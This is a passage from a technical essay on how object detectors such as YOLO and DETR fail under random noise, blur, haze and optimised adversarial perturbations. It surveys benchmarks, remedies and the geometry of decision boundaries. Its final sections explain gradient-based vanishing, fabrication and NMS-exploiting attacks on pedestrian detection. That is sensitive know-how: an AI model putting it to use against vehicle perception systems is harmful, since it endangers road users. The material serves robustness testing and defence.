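Let σ be 8 grey levels, or 0.0314 on the 0 to 1 scale, and suppose that the detector loses the pedestrian in 1% of the noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so the nearest failure is 0.0314 × 2.326 = 0.073 away. The noise itself has a length of about 0.0314 × 1,109 = 34.8, which is about 480 times that distance. If the shortest harmful change were spread evenly over all 1,228,800 values, each would move by 0.017 grey levels.

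The distance grows very slowly as the detector becomes more reliable.

| Share of noisy copies that fail (σ = 8 grey levels) | Distance to the nearest failure | Average change per value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.040 | 0.009 grey levels |
| 1% | 0.073 | 0.017 grey levels |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.117 | 0.027 grey levels |
| 1 in a million | 0.149 | 0.034 grey levels |

Cutting the failure rate under noise from 1% to one in a million, a factor of ten thousand, only doubles the distance from the photograph to the nearest failure. A detector can therefore be right nearly all the time and still fail on an image very close to an ordinary photograph.

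Real borders are not exactly flat, so for the clean image the formula is an estimate. For the noisy copies, Ford and colleagues give a theorem that holds for a border of any shape. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a 1970s result in probability theory. Among all sets of failures that contain a share p of the noisy copies, a set with a flat border has the fewest noisy copies within any given distance of it. With a flat border, half of the copies lie within σ|Φ⁻¹(p)| of a failure, so with any other shape at least half do. In the example, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.073 of an image the detector fails on, and at least 99% are within 0.146.

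The theorem does not guarantee a failure near the clean photograph. Suppose a detector fails on exactly those images that are more than 34.83 away from the clean one. About 1% of the noisy copies land beyond that distance, and the rest fall just short of it, so they are close to a failure, as the theorem requires. But the clean photograph is 34.83 away from the nearest failure, which is about the length of the noise.

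Real classifiers look much more like the wall than like this sphere. Ford and colleagues took several classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, found the noise level at which 1% of each image's noisy copies fail, and then searched for the nearest failure. Most images lay close to the predicted line, but some were far from it. For one CIFAR-10 image, the predicted distance to the nearest failure was 0.081, and the search found one at 0.159. For a photograph of a panda, the predicted distance to the label "miniature poodle" was 0.246 and the search found that label at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024.

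Ford and colleagues also found an exception to the pattern. A handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist small attacks was less accurate under heavy Gaussian noise than an ordinary one (78.2% against 96.9%). They explain that the attack-resistant classifier violates the flat-wall assumption.

Failures under random noise are evidence that other failures are close to the original image, but the absence of such failures is very weak evidence that none are close. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found a small harmful change for 94.2% of the ImageNet photographs they gave to the classifier ResNet50. They then tried 2,000 random changes on those photographs, up to ten times as long as the harmful one, and only 2.5% of the photographs failed even once. This is expected if the decision boundary is flat, because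 random noise would then have to be nearly 400 times as long as the harmful change to cross it.

Their results on CIFAR-10 fit a flat boundary less well. The images are so small that √d is only 55, but random changes ten times as long as the harmful one should still almost never cause a failure. About 41% of the vulnerable images failed at least once. The boundaries could be curved, or the attack may not have found the shortest harmful change. If the change it found was 1.7 times as long as the shortest, a failure somewhere in 2,000 draws would be normal.

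### What rounding does to the example

Rounding to whole grey levels erases the evenly spread change in the example, because 0.017 is far below half a level. Harmful changes in whole levels are still possible. The distance to the decision boundary, 0.073, is 18.6 grey levels, and changing 346 values by one level each moves the image that far, since 18.6² ≈ 346. These changes reach the boundary only if the detector's score depends on those 346 values and hardly on the others. If the score is instead equally sensitive to all 1,228,800 values, each one-level change in the right direction moves the image 1/1,109 of a grey level towards the boundary, so about 20,600 values, or 1.7% of the total, must change. Changing every value by one level in the right direction would move the image 60 times as far as necessary.

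Choosing the directions at random would almost never work. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by one level, the chance of moving 18.6 grey levels towards the wall is below 1 in 10⁷⁵. But an attacker who can calculate the directions can more than cover that distance, even at ε = 1/255.

Rounding a noisy copy to whole grey levels also changes the image, moving it by about 1.25, or 17 times the distance to the nearest failure in the example. This does little harm because the rounding errors are unrelated to the direction of that failure. Franceschi and colleagues modelled rounding as evenly distributed random noise and predicted that classifiers would tolerate a great deal of it. In their tests, VGG-19 kept its label for most photographs, even when they were rounded to 3 bits, which allow only eight levels.

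### Fine detail that people do not use

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) looked to spatial frequencies to explain why images lie so close to the decision boundary and which patterns push them towards it. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad, slow changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies. Noise that is weak compared with the whole picture can therefore be strong compared with the fine detail.

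This matters because networks can rely on fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on photographs that kept only their high frequencies. People could see almost nothing in these pictures, but the classifiers labelled more than half of them correctly. The group also added one wave pattern at a time to normal photographs. An ordinary classifier was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some single patterns cut its accuracy from 76% to below 30%.

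Training on noisy images teaches a network to rely less on fine detail, but it can reduce accuracy when fog or low contrast alters mainly the low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, this training raised accuracy under speckle noise from 70% to 92%, but lowered it from 90% to 72% in artificial fog and from 82% to 57% at reduced contrast. An engineer who trains a detector against sensor noise should therefore retest it in fog.

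The frequency account can be combined with the flat wall, because Franceschi and colleagues extended the √d result to Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. If all the noise falls into a tenth of the directions, and these account for half of the network's sensitivity, their formula implies that noise with only 1/√5, or about 45%, of the norm of evenly spread noise does the same damage. Two kinds of noise with the same PSNR can thus differ in how much they harm a detector.

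Yin and colleagues themselves report results that frequency does not explain. Training a classifier on noise with the same frequencies as fog, which they expected to help it cope with fog, reduced its accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74% to 46%. Optimised perturbations were spread over all frequencies for an ordinary classifier and shifted towards low frequencies for one trained to resist attacks. Filtering out fine detail, for example with JPEG compression, should therefore not be expected to stop an attacker.

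### Feature compression

Gao, Lu and colleagues argue in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024; published at ICLR 2026) that the gap between random and worst-case noise cannot explain why neural networks are fragile, because nearly every classifier has such a gap, including the best possible one. They instead compare the network's worst case with that of the best possible classifier.

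The paper's basic example has d images, each made of d random numbers and each in its own class. The best classifier assigns an input to the nearest image. The images lie about √(2d) apart, so a change must cover half that distance, or about 0.7√d, to cause an error. A linear network can also classify the images by outputting 1 for the right class and 0 for every other. To output exactly 0 for the other d − 1 images, its weights for a class must be perpendicular to all of them, which leaves only one possible direction. The image has a length of about √d but extends only about 1 along this direction, so a change of roughly that size can reduce the output for the right class to 0. The paper calls this feature compression. The best classifier's tolerance grows with √d, while the network's stays constant.

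Gao and colleagues prove this for linear networks with any number of layers, and for a harder task with 2^d images in two classes. For ordinary, non-linear networks, they give an approximation that assumes the network's output changes about equally steeply across all relevant inputs.

The paper's experiments with linear networks support the theory but also show that fragility is not inevitable, even in the paper's own example. Using inputs of only 12 numbers, the researchers trained networks until ten of them classified every training image correctly, then compared each one's robustness with that of the best classifier. In one run, the theory predicted that the network would have 0.148 of the best classifier's robustness, and the measured share was 0.166. In another, the theory predicted 0.074, but the network reached 0.779.

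In a University of Iowa statement (2026), Lu called adversarial fragility "a mathematical consequence" of feature compression. That claim is too strong for photographs, because the proofs cover linear networks on random data, and nobody knows the best possible classifier for real images. The group's student abstract is more cautiously titled *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, from a separate line of work, gives the idea some support. It reports that networks with certain compressible structures can have a few highly sensitive directions that an attacker can exploit.

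Robustness depends on training as well as the number of pixels. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) attacked classifiers at several image sizes. On two of its datasets, the most robust model at every size was one trained on attacked images.

The compression argument applies less directly to detectors than to classifiers. *Trust but Verify* (2019), on which the Iowa work builds, pointed out that a digit classifier reduces 784 pixel values to 10 outputs and so must discard much of the information in the image. A YOLO model with 8,400 boxes, each with four coordinates and scores for COCO's 80 classes, outputs 705,600 numbers, more than half as many as it receives. But whether the model detects a given pedestrian depends on only a few of those scores, so compression could still make the detection of single objects fragile. This is a conjecture, because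 the proofs do not cover boxes.

### What carries over to thresholds and NMS

All of these groups worked with classifiers, but the theorem in Ford and colleagues' paper applies unchanged to detectors. It requires only Gaussian noise and a set of inputs that count as failures, and an engineer can define a failure as "no correct box for this pedestrian after the threshold and NMS". Clipping doesn't invalidate the result because it never moves two images further apart, but rounding can, for the reasons above.

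The √d factor and the formula for the clean image are less certain, because they assume a nearly flat border. For a pedestrian with a single usable box, the border is the surface where the box's score equals the threshold of 0.25. This is similar to a classifier's border, where two class scores are equal. The single-box case may also be the most common in practice, since most missed objects in Miller and colleagues' study had a well-placed box whose score was too low.

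When several boxes fit the pedestrian well, the detector misses the pedestrian only if all of them fail at once, so the border between detection and a miss has corners. If two boxes respond to unrelated noise patterns and each drops below the threshold in 10% of the noisy copies at σ = 8, both drop in only 1%. The spare box therefore cuts misses under random noise tenfold. It protects poorly against an attacker, who needs a change only about 1.4 times as large, because the nearest image on which both boxes fail is at 0.040 × √2 = 0.057, compared with 0.040 for one box. In a real detector, the spare box would protect less in both cases, because neighbouring boxes depend on many of the same pixels and their scores probably rise and fall together.

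NMS adds more corners to the border, because a badly placed box deletes a good one only if it meets several conditions at once. Noise can change the two boxes' scores, and it can also change their overlap by moving them. Kao, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Localization-Aware Active Learning for Object Detection*, used this movement, under Gaussian noise with σ from 8 to 48 grey levels, to pick out images on which a detector was unsure of an object's position. Fawzi and colleagues examined the flatness of borders only for classifiers, so applying the factor of 1,109 to a detector is an extrapolation, and the true figure could differ from one pedestrian to the next.

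## Experiments with random noise, blur and haze

Anyone can add noise, blur or haze to test images, without searching for a harmful change, and count the objects the detector then misses. This is easier than measuring how flat the detector's decision boundaries are.

### Person detectors under blur and haze

Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, tested several person detectors on images with common kinds of damage, including haze and defocus blur. Haze hides far objects more than near ones, and the blur from an unfocused lens also varies with distance, so a filter that treats every pixel alike is unrealistic. The group therefore used stereo images, taken by two cameras side by side, to work out the distance to each point. In the standard model of haze, the remaining contrast is e^(−βd), where d is the distance and β the density of the haze.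 Haze that leaves 61% of an object's contrast at 50 metres leaves 37% at 100 metres and 14% at 200.

The group reports cases in which performance "drops catastrophically in response to barely perceptible changes". Philip Koopman, one of its members, showed the worst images for the MS-CNN detector in a blog post also titled *Putting image manipulations in context* (2018). Lowering the confidence threshold will often let a detector find a person it lost after such a change, but it also lets through more false detections. To measure this effect, the group took the score of the person's box in each image and calculated the average number of false boxes per image the detector would report with its threshold at that score. In the worst images, moderate blur or haze raised this number by three to five orders of magnitude.

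Suppose that before the change, a threshold low enough to keep the person gives one false alarm in 10,000 images, or one every five and a half minutes at 30 images a second. An increase of three orders of magnitude makes it three false alarms a second, and an increase of five makes it ten in every image. No car could drive with such a detector, so in practice the threshold would stay where it was and the detector would miss the person.

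The measure tracks one person at a time and does not depend on a choice of threshold, so it is more informative than an average score. But Koopman's examples are the images with the largest change, so they do not show how often this happens. The blur and haze were also "moderate", so a viewer may well have noticed them.

### COCO-C and the strength of its noise

A year later, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted an existing test for classifiers to detectors. They applied the test's 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to three collections of photographs. The COCO version, COCO-C, became the usual benchmark. The group also released software that applies the same corruptions to any image.

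A severity level does not specify how strong the noise is. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured the noise strength by comparing altered COCO images with their originals. They did the same for a second set of image changes, from research on how people judge picture quality. The table gives their PSNR values and the σ each implies.

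| Severity level | COCO-C "Gaussian noise" | Picture-quality set, "white noise" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.3 dB, σ ≈ 19 | 30.2 dB, σ ≈ 8 |
| 2 | 19.0 dB, σ ≈ 29 | 27.3 dB, σ ≈ 11 |
| 3 | 15.8 dB, σ ≈ 41 | 25.5 dB, σ ≈ 13 |
| 4 | 13.1 dB, σ ≈ 56 | 23.4 dB, σ ≈ 17 |
| 5 | 10.6 dB, σ ≈ 75 | 20.5 dB, σ ≈ 24 |

Even the mildest noise in COCO-C is visible, so COCO-C does not test imperceptible noise. That noise has a mean squared change of about 380, more than the fourth level of the picture-quality set. A change limited to 16 grey levels has a mean squared change of at most 256, and people in the study of pose programs already noticed changes of that size. The first level of the picture-quality set is a better test of noise that is easy to miss, because it is about as strong as the noise in the YOLOv4 street photograph.

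PSNR also cannot put noise and haze on one scale. The mildest fog in COCO-C has a PSNR of 13.9 dB, the same as Gaussian noise with a σ of about 51, because fog brightens the whole picture. Some levels are out of order, such as the third level of the colour-saturation change, which alters images less than the second. The "elastic" change bends the picture but leaves the labelled boxes where they were, so a detector loses points for correctly placed boxes.

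Current detectors lose about half of their mAP on the full COCO-C benchmark. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that mAP falls from 46.1 on clean images to 25.5 on COCO-C for YOLOv8s, from 39.8 to 19.9 for YOLOv5s, and from 36.3 to 17.1 for RetinaNet. These figures are averages over all corruption types and over severity levels from mild to severe. *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a benchmark of surveillance images, reports that Gaussian noise or motion blur at the highest severity level cuts RetinaNet's mAP to about a third of its clean value.

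### Recent YOLO versions under noise

*Evaluating the Impact of Gaussian Noise on YOLO-Based Object Detection*, posted in July 2026, used weaker noise than most of COCO-C. It tested five YOLO versions on 1,339 pictures of people and things that resemble people, such as statues and mannequins. The table gives mAP@50 as a percentage, where a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

| Model | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 | σ = 20 | σ = 30 |
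|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8m | 89.9 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 89.1 | 87.6 | 86.8 |
| YOLOv9m | 88.5 | 87.9 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 86.5 |
| YOLOv10m | 87.7 | 86.5 | 87.4 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 |
| YOLOv11m | 88.3 | 89.0 | 84.6 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 84.3 |
| YOLOv12m | 89.1 | 88.2 | 88.6 | 87.1 | 86.2 | 86.5 |

Even at σ = 30, where the noise is visible as heavy grain, no model's score fell by more than 4 points. At σ = 10 the losses were at most 2 points, no larger than the changes between neighbouring noise levels. YOLOv8m scored lower at σ = 1 than at σ = 10, and YOLOv11m's score fell by more than 4 points between σ = 1 and σ = 5, then recovered half of that loss at σ = 10.

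One network tested on one set of images would be unlikely to behave like that. The paper states that it tested detectors trained only on clean images. But it later compares six denoising options, including "no denoising", and says that retraining followed each of them. The scores for "no denoising" cover the same range as those in the noise test. The paper also takes the clean scores as the best over all rounds of training "to keep cross-noise comparisons consistent", which makes sense only if every column has its own training run. The table may therefore show detectors already trained on noise of the same strength. If so, the fall of 3 points is what remains after that training, and a detector trained only on clean images would probably lose more.

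Nabahirwa and colleagues, who trained on unaltered images, got much worse results. With noise in their underwater test images, YOLOv12m fell from 77.0 to 19.2 mAP@50, YOLOv8m from 75.8 to 18.1 and YOLO11m from 75.2 to 14.3. A second table in the paper gives 29.2 for what appears to be the same YOLOv12m test, so the exact size of that fall is uncertain. Noise did far more damage than blur, which reduced YOLOv12m to 55.7, or a green or blue tint, which lowered its score by 1 to 3 points.

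The group added Gaussian noise with σ = 10 and also turned 1% of the pixels fully black or white, so this result can't be attributed to the Gaussian noise alone. For a pixel value v, the average squared change from such a speck is ((255 − v)² + v²) / 2, which is at least 16,256. Specks on 1% of pixels thus add at least about 163 to the mean squared change, while the Gaussian noise adds only 100. The specks, which are easy to see, caused most of the disturbance.

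Even so, the total corresponds to a σ of about 16, and the detectors in the July study lost little at σ = 20. The noise in training may explain part of the gap. The pictures may explain another part, since sea animals in murky water already have little contrast and the same noise hides more of them. A test on land falls between the two. *Evaluating the Impact of Gaussian Noise* lists a 2025 study by Gholinavaz and colleagues, in which Gaussian noise lowered YOLOv8m from 71.2 to 63.9 mAP@50 on traffic pictures taken in bad weather.

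### Noise before and after resizing

An engineer also has to know where in the software the noise enters. Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler (2026), in *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, photographed workshop tools from above, as a robot's camera would see them, and added black and white specks to the pictures. They then used two methods to shrink the pictures to the network's input size. Bilinear interpolation, the usual method in YOLO software, computes each new pixel from the four nearest old ones, while area interpolation averages all the old pixels that the new one replaces.

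| Model | mAP with area interpolation | mAP with bilinear interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 79.5% | 27.7% |
| YOLOv8 | 78.3% | 29.4% |
| YOLOv9 | 78.9% | 28.5% |
| YOLOv10 | 75.6% | 28.0% |
| YOLO11 | 74.6% | 21.8% |

The resizing method mattered about ten times as much as the choice of model because resizing methods average different numbers of pixels. Averaging n independent noise values divides their standard deviation by √n. If a camera's picture is four times as wide and four times as tall as the network's input, area interpolation averages 16 pixels into one and reduces a σ of 20 to 5. Bilinear interpolation uses at most 4 of the 16 and cannot reduce σ below 10.

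Resizing averages out some of the noise, so the σ measured on the camera's full picture can be several times the σ that reaches the detector. When Niżeniec and colleagues tested on COCO, they added the noise after resizing, so none of it was averaged out, and it became one of the most harmful changes. If two test reports both list σ = 20 but omit when the noise was added or how the software resized the picture, the inputs may have been very different.

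### Transformer detectors and newer versions

Most YOLO models build up their picture of a scene from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while transformer detectors such as DETR let every part of the image influence every box. *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images* (Zou, Zhang and Wijaya, 2023) found that this wider view did not make DETR more robust to noise. Two versions of DETR were more accurate than YOLOv5m on clean images but generally less accurate on corrupted ones, and much less accurate on images with black and white specks. In one picture of a cat, the region that DETR linked to a point on the animal shrank as the specks increased, until it covered only the pixels around that point.

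Newer transformers seem to have the same problem. OD-VIRAT reports that Deformable-DETR, like RetinaNet, lost about two thirds of its mAP at the highest noise level. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and the transformer RT-DETR on a mixture of corruptions and found the same downward trend in all four.

Newer YOLO versions are not reliably more robust. YOLOv12m scored highest on clean images in the underwater tests and, by a small margin, also under noise, but it still lost three quarters of its accuracy. The July study lists a 2025 comparison by Apostolidis and Papakostas in which YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, the oldest versions, were the most robust to Gaussian noise. Niżeniec and colleagues found hardly any difference in robustness between versions, although on COCO the larger models of each version did better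 than the smaller ones.

### How a stable average can hide lost objects

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 objects and a detector finds 800 of them in the original images. Noise then makes it lose 30 of these and find 25 that it had missed.

| | Found with noise | Missed with noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the original | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Missed in the original | 25 | 175 | 200 |
| Total | 795 | 205 | 1,000 |

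With the noise, the detector loses 30 objects it had found, or 3.75% of them, and finds 25 it had missed. Recall and precision barely reflect these changes. Recall drops from 80.0% to 79.5%, and if the detector also reports 100 false boxes both with and without the noise, precision drops from 88.9% to 88.8%. For a car, the 25 new detections do not make up for the 30 lost ones, because they are different objects in different places.

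Published scores include only the totals in the bottom row and the right-hand column. These totals show that losses exceeded gains by 5, but not how many objects the detector lost. It could have lost 5 objects and gained none, or lost 205 and gained all 200 that it had originally missed. A fall of half a point in recall is therefore compatible with losing anywhere from 0.6% to 26% of the objects originally detected.

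The same calculation can be applied to real results from the July study, where YOLOv8m's recall fell from 85.7% without noise to 83.1% at σ = 30. If both figures are accurate, the noise made the detector miss between 3% and 20% of the people it had found without noise. At σ = 10, where recall was 85.0%, the range is 0.8% to 17.5%. The upper ends are implausible because they require the detector to find, with noise, every person it had missed without it, but any value in between is consistent with the published numbers.

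mAP is even less informative about this, because it also counts boxes below the working threshold. Becker and colleagues, for example, kept every box with a score of at least 0.001 when they tested detectors on their altered images.

Average confidence can also mislead. *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving* (Khandal and Vidyarthi, 2021) reports that the mean confidence of YOLOv3's boxes on road scenes was 0.953 on clean images, 0.922 with Gaussian noise, 0.887 with blur and 0.858 with both. Over the same kind of change, the share of wrong or missing detections almost doubled, from 14% to about 27%. The mean can hide losses because it leaves out objects that score below the threshold. If three boxes score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30 and noise lowers each score by 0.06, the third box falls below the threshold at 0.24, and the mean of the reported boxes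 rises from 0.73 to 0.89.

None of these studies counts the individual objects that a detector lost and gained on ordinary images, and the literature seems to lack such a count. The closest result is for event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel (events) instead of whole images. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) measured the share of labelled objects that a detector found over 165 frames of one daylight recording. The share was 88% with the full signal, 87% with added noise, 64% with most of the events removed, and 2% with both noise added and most events removed.

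The drop from 88% to 87% has the same ambiguity as before, since it could mean 1 object lost in 100 or 13 lost and 12 gained. The fall to 2% is more important because it shows that noise with almost no effect on a strong signal almost eliminated detection when the signal was weak. According to the paper, darkness has this combined effect, producing fewer real events and more false ones. The noise was artificial and event cameras work differently from ordinary ones, but the arithmetic of signal and noise is the same for both. A noise test on bright daylight pictures could therefore make a detector seem far better at night than it is.

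Counting flips would not be difficult. A tester would run the same network with the same threshold on each original image and on perhaps 100 noisy copies of it, match the boxes to the labelled objects, and record how often each object disappeared. This would give the 30 and the 25 in the table rather than the difference between them. It would also distinguish an object that vanishes in every copy from one that vanishes in half of them and would flicker in a video.

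### Which objects disappear

Objects with scores near the detection threshold should be lost first. As a simple model, suppose the threshold is 0.25 and noise shifts each score by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03. An object with a score of 0.26 then falls below the threshold in 37% of the noisy copies, one at 0.31 in 2.3%, and one at 0.40 in less than one in a million. Under this model, faint noise removes only detections that scored slightly above the threshold, and the new detections come from candidates that scored slightly below it.

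The example pictures in *Evaluating the Impact of Gaussian Noise* roughly fit this pattern. At σ = 1 and σ = 5, most of the YOLO versions detected both people in a photograph, with scores of about 0.80 to 0.92. At σ = 20 and 30, scores dropped to between 0.34 and 0.60, and several versions detected only one of the two people, while mAP@50 for the whole collection changed by a few points.

However, noise can also hide objects that the detector finds with a high score. In one of Nabahirwa and colleagues' pictures, YOLOv12 found a sea cucumber with a score of 0.92 but missed it in the noisy version. In the simple model, the speckled noise must have lowered that score by at least 0.6 if the threshold was near the usual 0.25. Engineers therefore cannot protect a system against noise this strong by having it act only on detections that score well above the threshold.

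Small objects are at greater risk because they have fewer pixels over which noise can average out. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall covers 4,000 pixels, while one 8 wide and 20 tall covers 160. Noise therefore makes the average brightness of the smaller figure five times as uncertain, since √(4,000 / 160) = 5. A neural network does more than take averages, but experiments also suggest that small objects are more vulnerable. *Robust Onion* (2026) made photographs progressively coarser and tested GLIP, a detector that finds objects named in a text description. GLIP first merged neighbouring objects into a single box, which in a street scene would turn a group of pedestrians into one, and then missed the small objects.

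The kind of object matters as well. Khandal and Vidyarthi added artificial fog to road scenes and recorded the average precision for each class.

| Class | Light fog | Medium fog | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Cyclist | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Car | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Truck | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Sitting person | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

In medium fog, the mean score over all classes was 0.39, which was not close to the score for either cars or trucks. Pedestrians scored more than twice as high as sitting people, and the researchers suspect this is because sitting people were rare in the data. They simulated fog by blurring the whole image evenly. Unlike Pezzementi and colleagues, they did not account for distance, so real fog would probably make distant objects harder to detect than the table suggests.

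### Training on noisy images

The obvious remedy is to show the detector noise during training. Nabahirwa and colleagues trained YOLOv12m three times, with different shares of noisy pictures.

| Noisy pictures in training | mAP@50, original test images | mAP@50, noisy test images | Recall, noisy test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| 10% | 77.0 | 51.2 | 44.7% |
| 66% | 69.7 | 45.1 | 41.3% |

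Adding a small share of noisy images to the training data recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy without reducing accuracy on the original images. A large share lowered accuracy on the original images by 7 points and worked no better than the small share on noisy ones. The paper suggests that the network had adapted too closely to the noise patterns. The ideal share remains unknown because each mixture had only one training run, but the gain from the first 10% is too large to be chance. Even the best of the three detectors still missed more than half of the animals in the noisy images.

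Niżeniec and colleagues report an even larger benefit from varied training images, with YOLOv8 rising from 61% to 81% mAP on clean images. They added blur, colour shifts, rotation and brightness changes as well as noise, which expanded the training set from 439 images to 12,292. Because the number of passes through the data stayed the same, the network also trained for 28 times as many steps. The noise may therefore have contributed very little to the gain.

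Yang and colleagues compared how much each internal feature of a classifier changes when the input changes, and found that fewer features stay stable in the deeper layers. Their remedy picks out the most stable filters near the input during the first rounds of training and replaces the others with flipped and shuffled copies of the stable ones. This raised YOLOv8s's mAP from 25.5 to 27.0 on COCO-C, but lowered it from 46.1 to 45.0 on clean images. That trade-off may not be worthwhile for a car that drives mostly in clear weather.

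None of these remedies covers every kind of damage. Yin and colleagues showed that training a classifier against noise can make it worse in fog, which a test with only noise would not reveal.

### Denoising and monitoring

Another option is to remove noise from the image before passing it to the detector. *Evaluating the Impact of Gaussian Noise* compared five denoising methods. A Gaussian filter blurs the image slightly. BM3D finds similar patches in an image and filters them together. DnCNN is a network that estimates the noise so that it can be subtracted. The other two are autoencoders, networks that compress each patch and rebuild it. The researchers retrained each detector on the cleaned images. The table shows the average change in mAP@50 compared with no denoising, across all noise levels and detectors.

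| Method | Change in mAP@50 |
|---|---|
| BM3D | −0.5 points |
| Gaussian filter | −0.9 points |
| DnCNN | −1.3 points |
| Autoencoder tuned by a search algorithm | −3.2 points |
| Plain autoencoder | −3.5 points |

In the paper's own results, every method made detection worse on average, which contradicts its conclusion that retraining on denoised images "recovers a substantial fraction of the lost accuracy". For the Gaussian filter, the paper gives each detector's score at each noise level, so readers can check the average. At σ = 20 and σ = 30, where an engineer would most want the filter, it lowered the score of all five detectors. At weaker noise, it helped in 8 of 15 cases and hurt in 7, about what chance would give.

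The study does not support adding a denoiser, but how strongly it counts against one depends on how the detectors without denoising were trained, which is uncertain. If they had been trained without noisy images, then denoising the images and retraining was worse than doing nothing. If they had been trained on noisy images, the result shows only that a detector learns to handle noise better than a separate filter can remove it.

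A likely explanation is that denoisers remove detail along with the noise. According to the paper, the plain autoencoder restored pixel values best but was the worst for detection, and at σ = 30 a detector sometimes produced no boxes from its output. A denoised picture can look better and have a higher PSNR but lack the faint edges that separated a person from the background. Area interpolation also averages pixels, but the software has to shrink the picture anyway, so the averaging removes little that the detector could have used.

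A system can also try to detect that an image is degraded rather than repair it. Becker and colleagues argue in their paper on self-aware detection that an empty list of boxes is no evidence of an empty road, since a badly degraded image can also produce no detections. They added a small network that compares each image's internal features with the average for clean images and raises an alarm when the two are too far apart. It separated clean images from corrupted ones well, even for kinds of corruption that were not in its training. But the corruptions came from the same family as COCO-C, whose mildest noise people can already see. An image with imperceptible noise would probably lie close to the clean average and raise no alarm. The network also evaluates the image as a whole, so it can warn that an image is hazy but not that the detector has missed a pedestrian.

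## Experiments with changes optimised to cause failure

Random noise almost never matches one of the few patterns that would hide a pedestrian from the detector, so researchers calculate such a pattern instead. They need the weights of the detector or a similar one, and they set a limit beforehand on how much the image may change.

### Following the gradient

During training, the software computes a loss, a number that grows as the detector's output gets further from the right answer. A detector's loss usually adds up penalties for wrong class labels, badly placed boxes and wrong scores for whether a box contains an object. The software then calculates the gradient, which measures how much a slight increase in each of the network's weights would change the loss, and adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller.

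An attack uses the same calculation on the image. The weights stay fixed, and the gradient gives, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and how steeply. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, define the task as a search for the change δ that does the most harm:

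maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here x is the image, y the correct answer and L the loss. The gradient describes the loss only close to the current image, so one large step in its direction often misses the worst change. The software takes a small step, recalculates the gradient and repeats, between 10 and 100 times in most of the experiments below. After each step, it limits the total change in each pixel value to ε. Because every value moves in its harmful direction, the tiny effects on the score add up instead of cancelling out.

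### Vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling

The attacker chooses which failure to cause by setting the answer that the loss compares with the output, and by moving the output towards or away from that answer. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*, describe how this works in TOG, a widely used set of attacks from 2020. For a vanishing attack, the "correct" answer is an empty list, and the software changes the pixel values to bring the output closer to it. Fabrication uses the same empty list but changes the values in the opposite direction, so that the detector reports more and more boxes. In a mislabelling attack, the list contains the real objects with wrong labels, such as the second most likely class for each one.

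To fool a classifier, an attacker only has to push one class score past another. A detector is harder to fool because the same altered image has to suppress every box that fits a pedestrian. If the attack lowers only the best box's score, non-maximum suppression (NMS) no longer removes the next-best box, and the pedestrian can still be detected. Setting the attack's target output to an empty list of detections addresses this, because the loss then counts every candidate box that still responds to an object.

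The extra boxes give very little protection. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) reports a vanishing attack on SSD, a single-pass detector like YOLO, using PASCAL VOC photographs. A root-mean-square change of at most 1.5 grey levels reduced SSD's mAP at an IoU of 0.5 from 78.7 to 2.2.

Attackers can also exploit NMS, a step that classifiers don't have. ShiftAttack raises the scores of badly placed boxes until NMS keeps them and removes the good ones, as happened with boxes B and A in the pedestrian example. PhantomSponges, a fabrication attack, gives NMS so many false boxes to process that the detector also slows down.

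### Optimised and random changes at equal strength

Attack studies and noise studies usually measure strength differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Görnhardt and colleagues measure both by the root mean square of the change in grey levels. They call this ε, although it is an average, not a limit on each value. For Gaussian noise, it equals σ. Their attacks also changed no value by more than ε, so the optimised changes were no stronger than the random ones.

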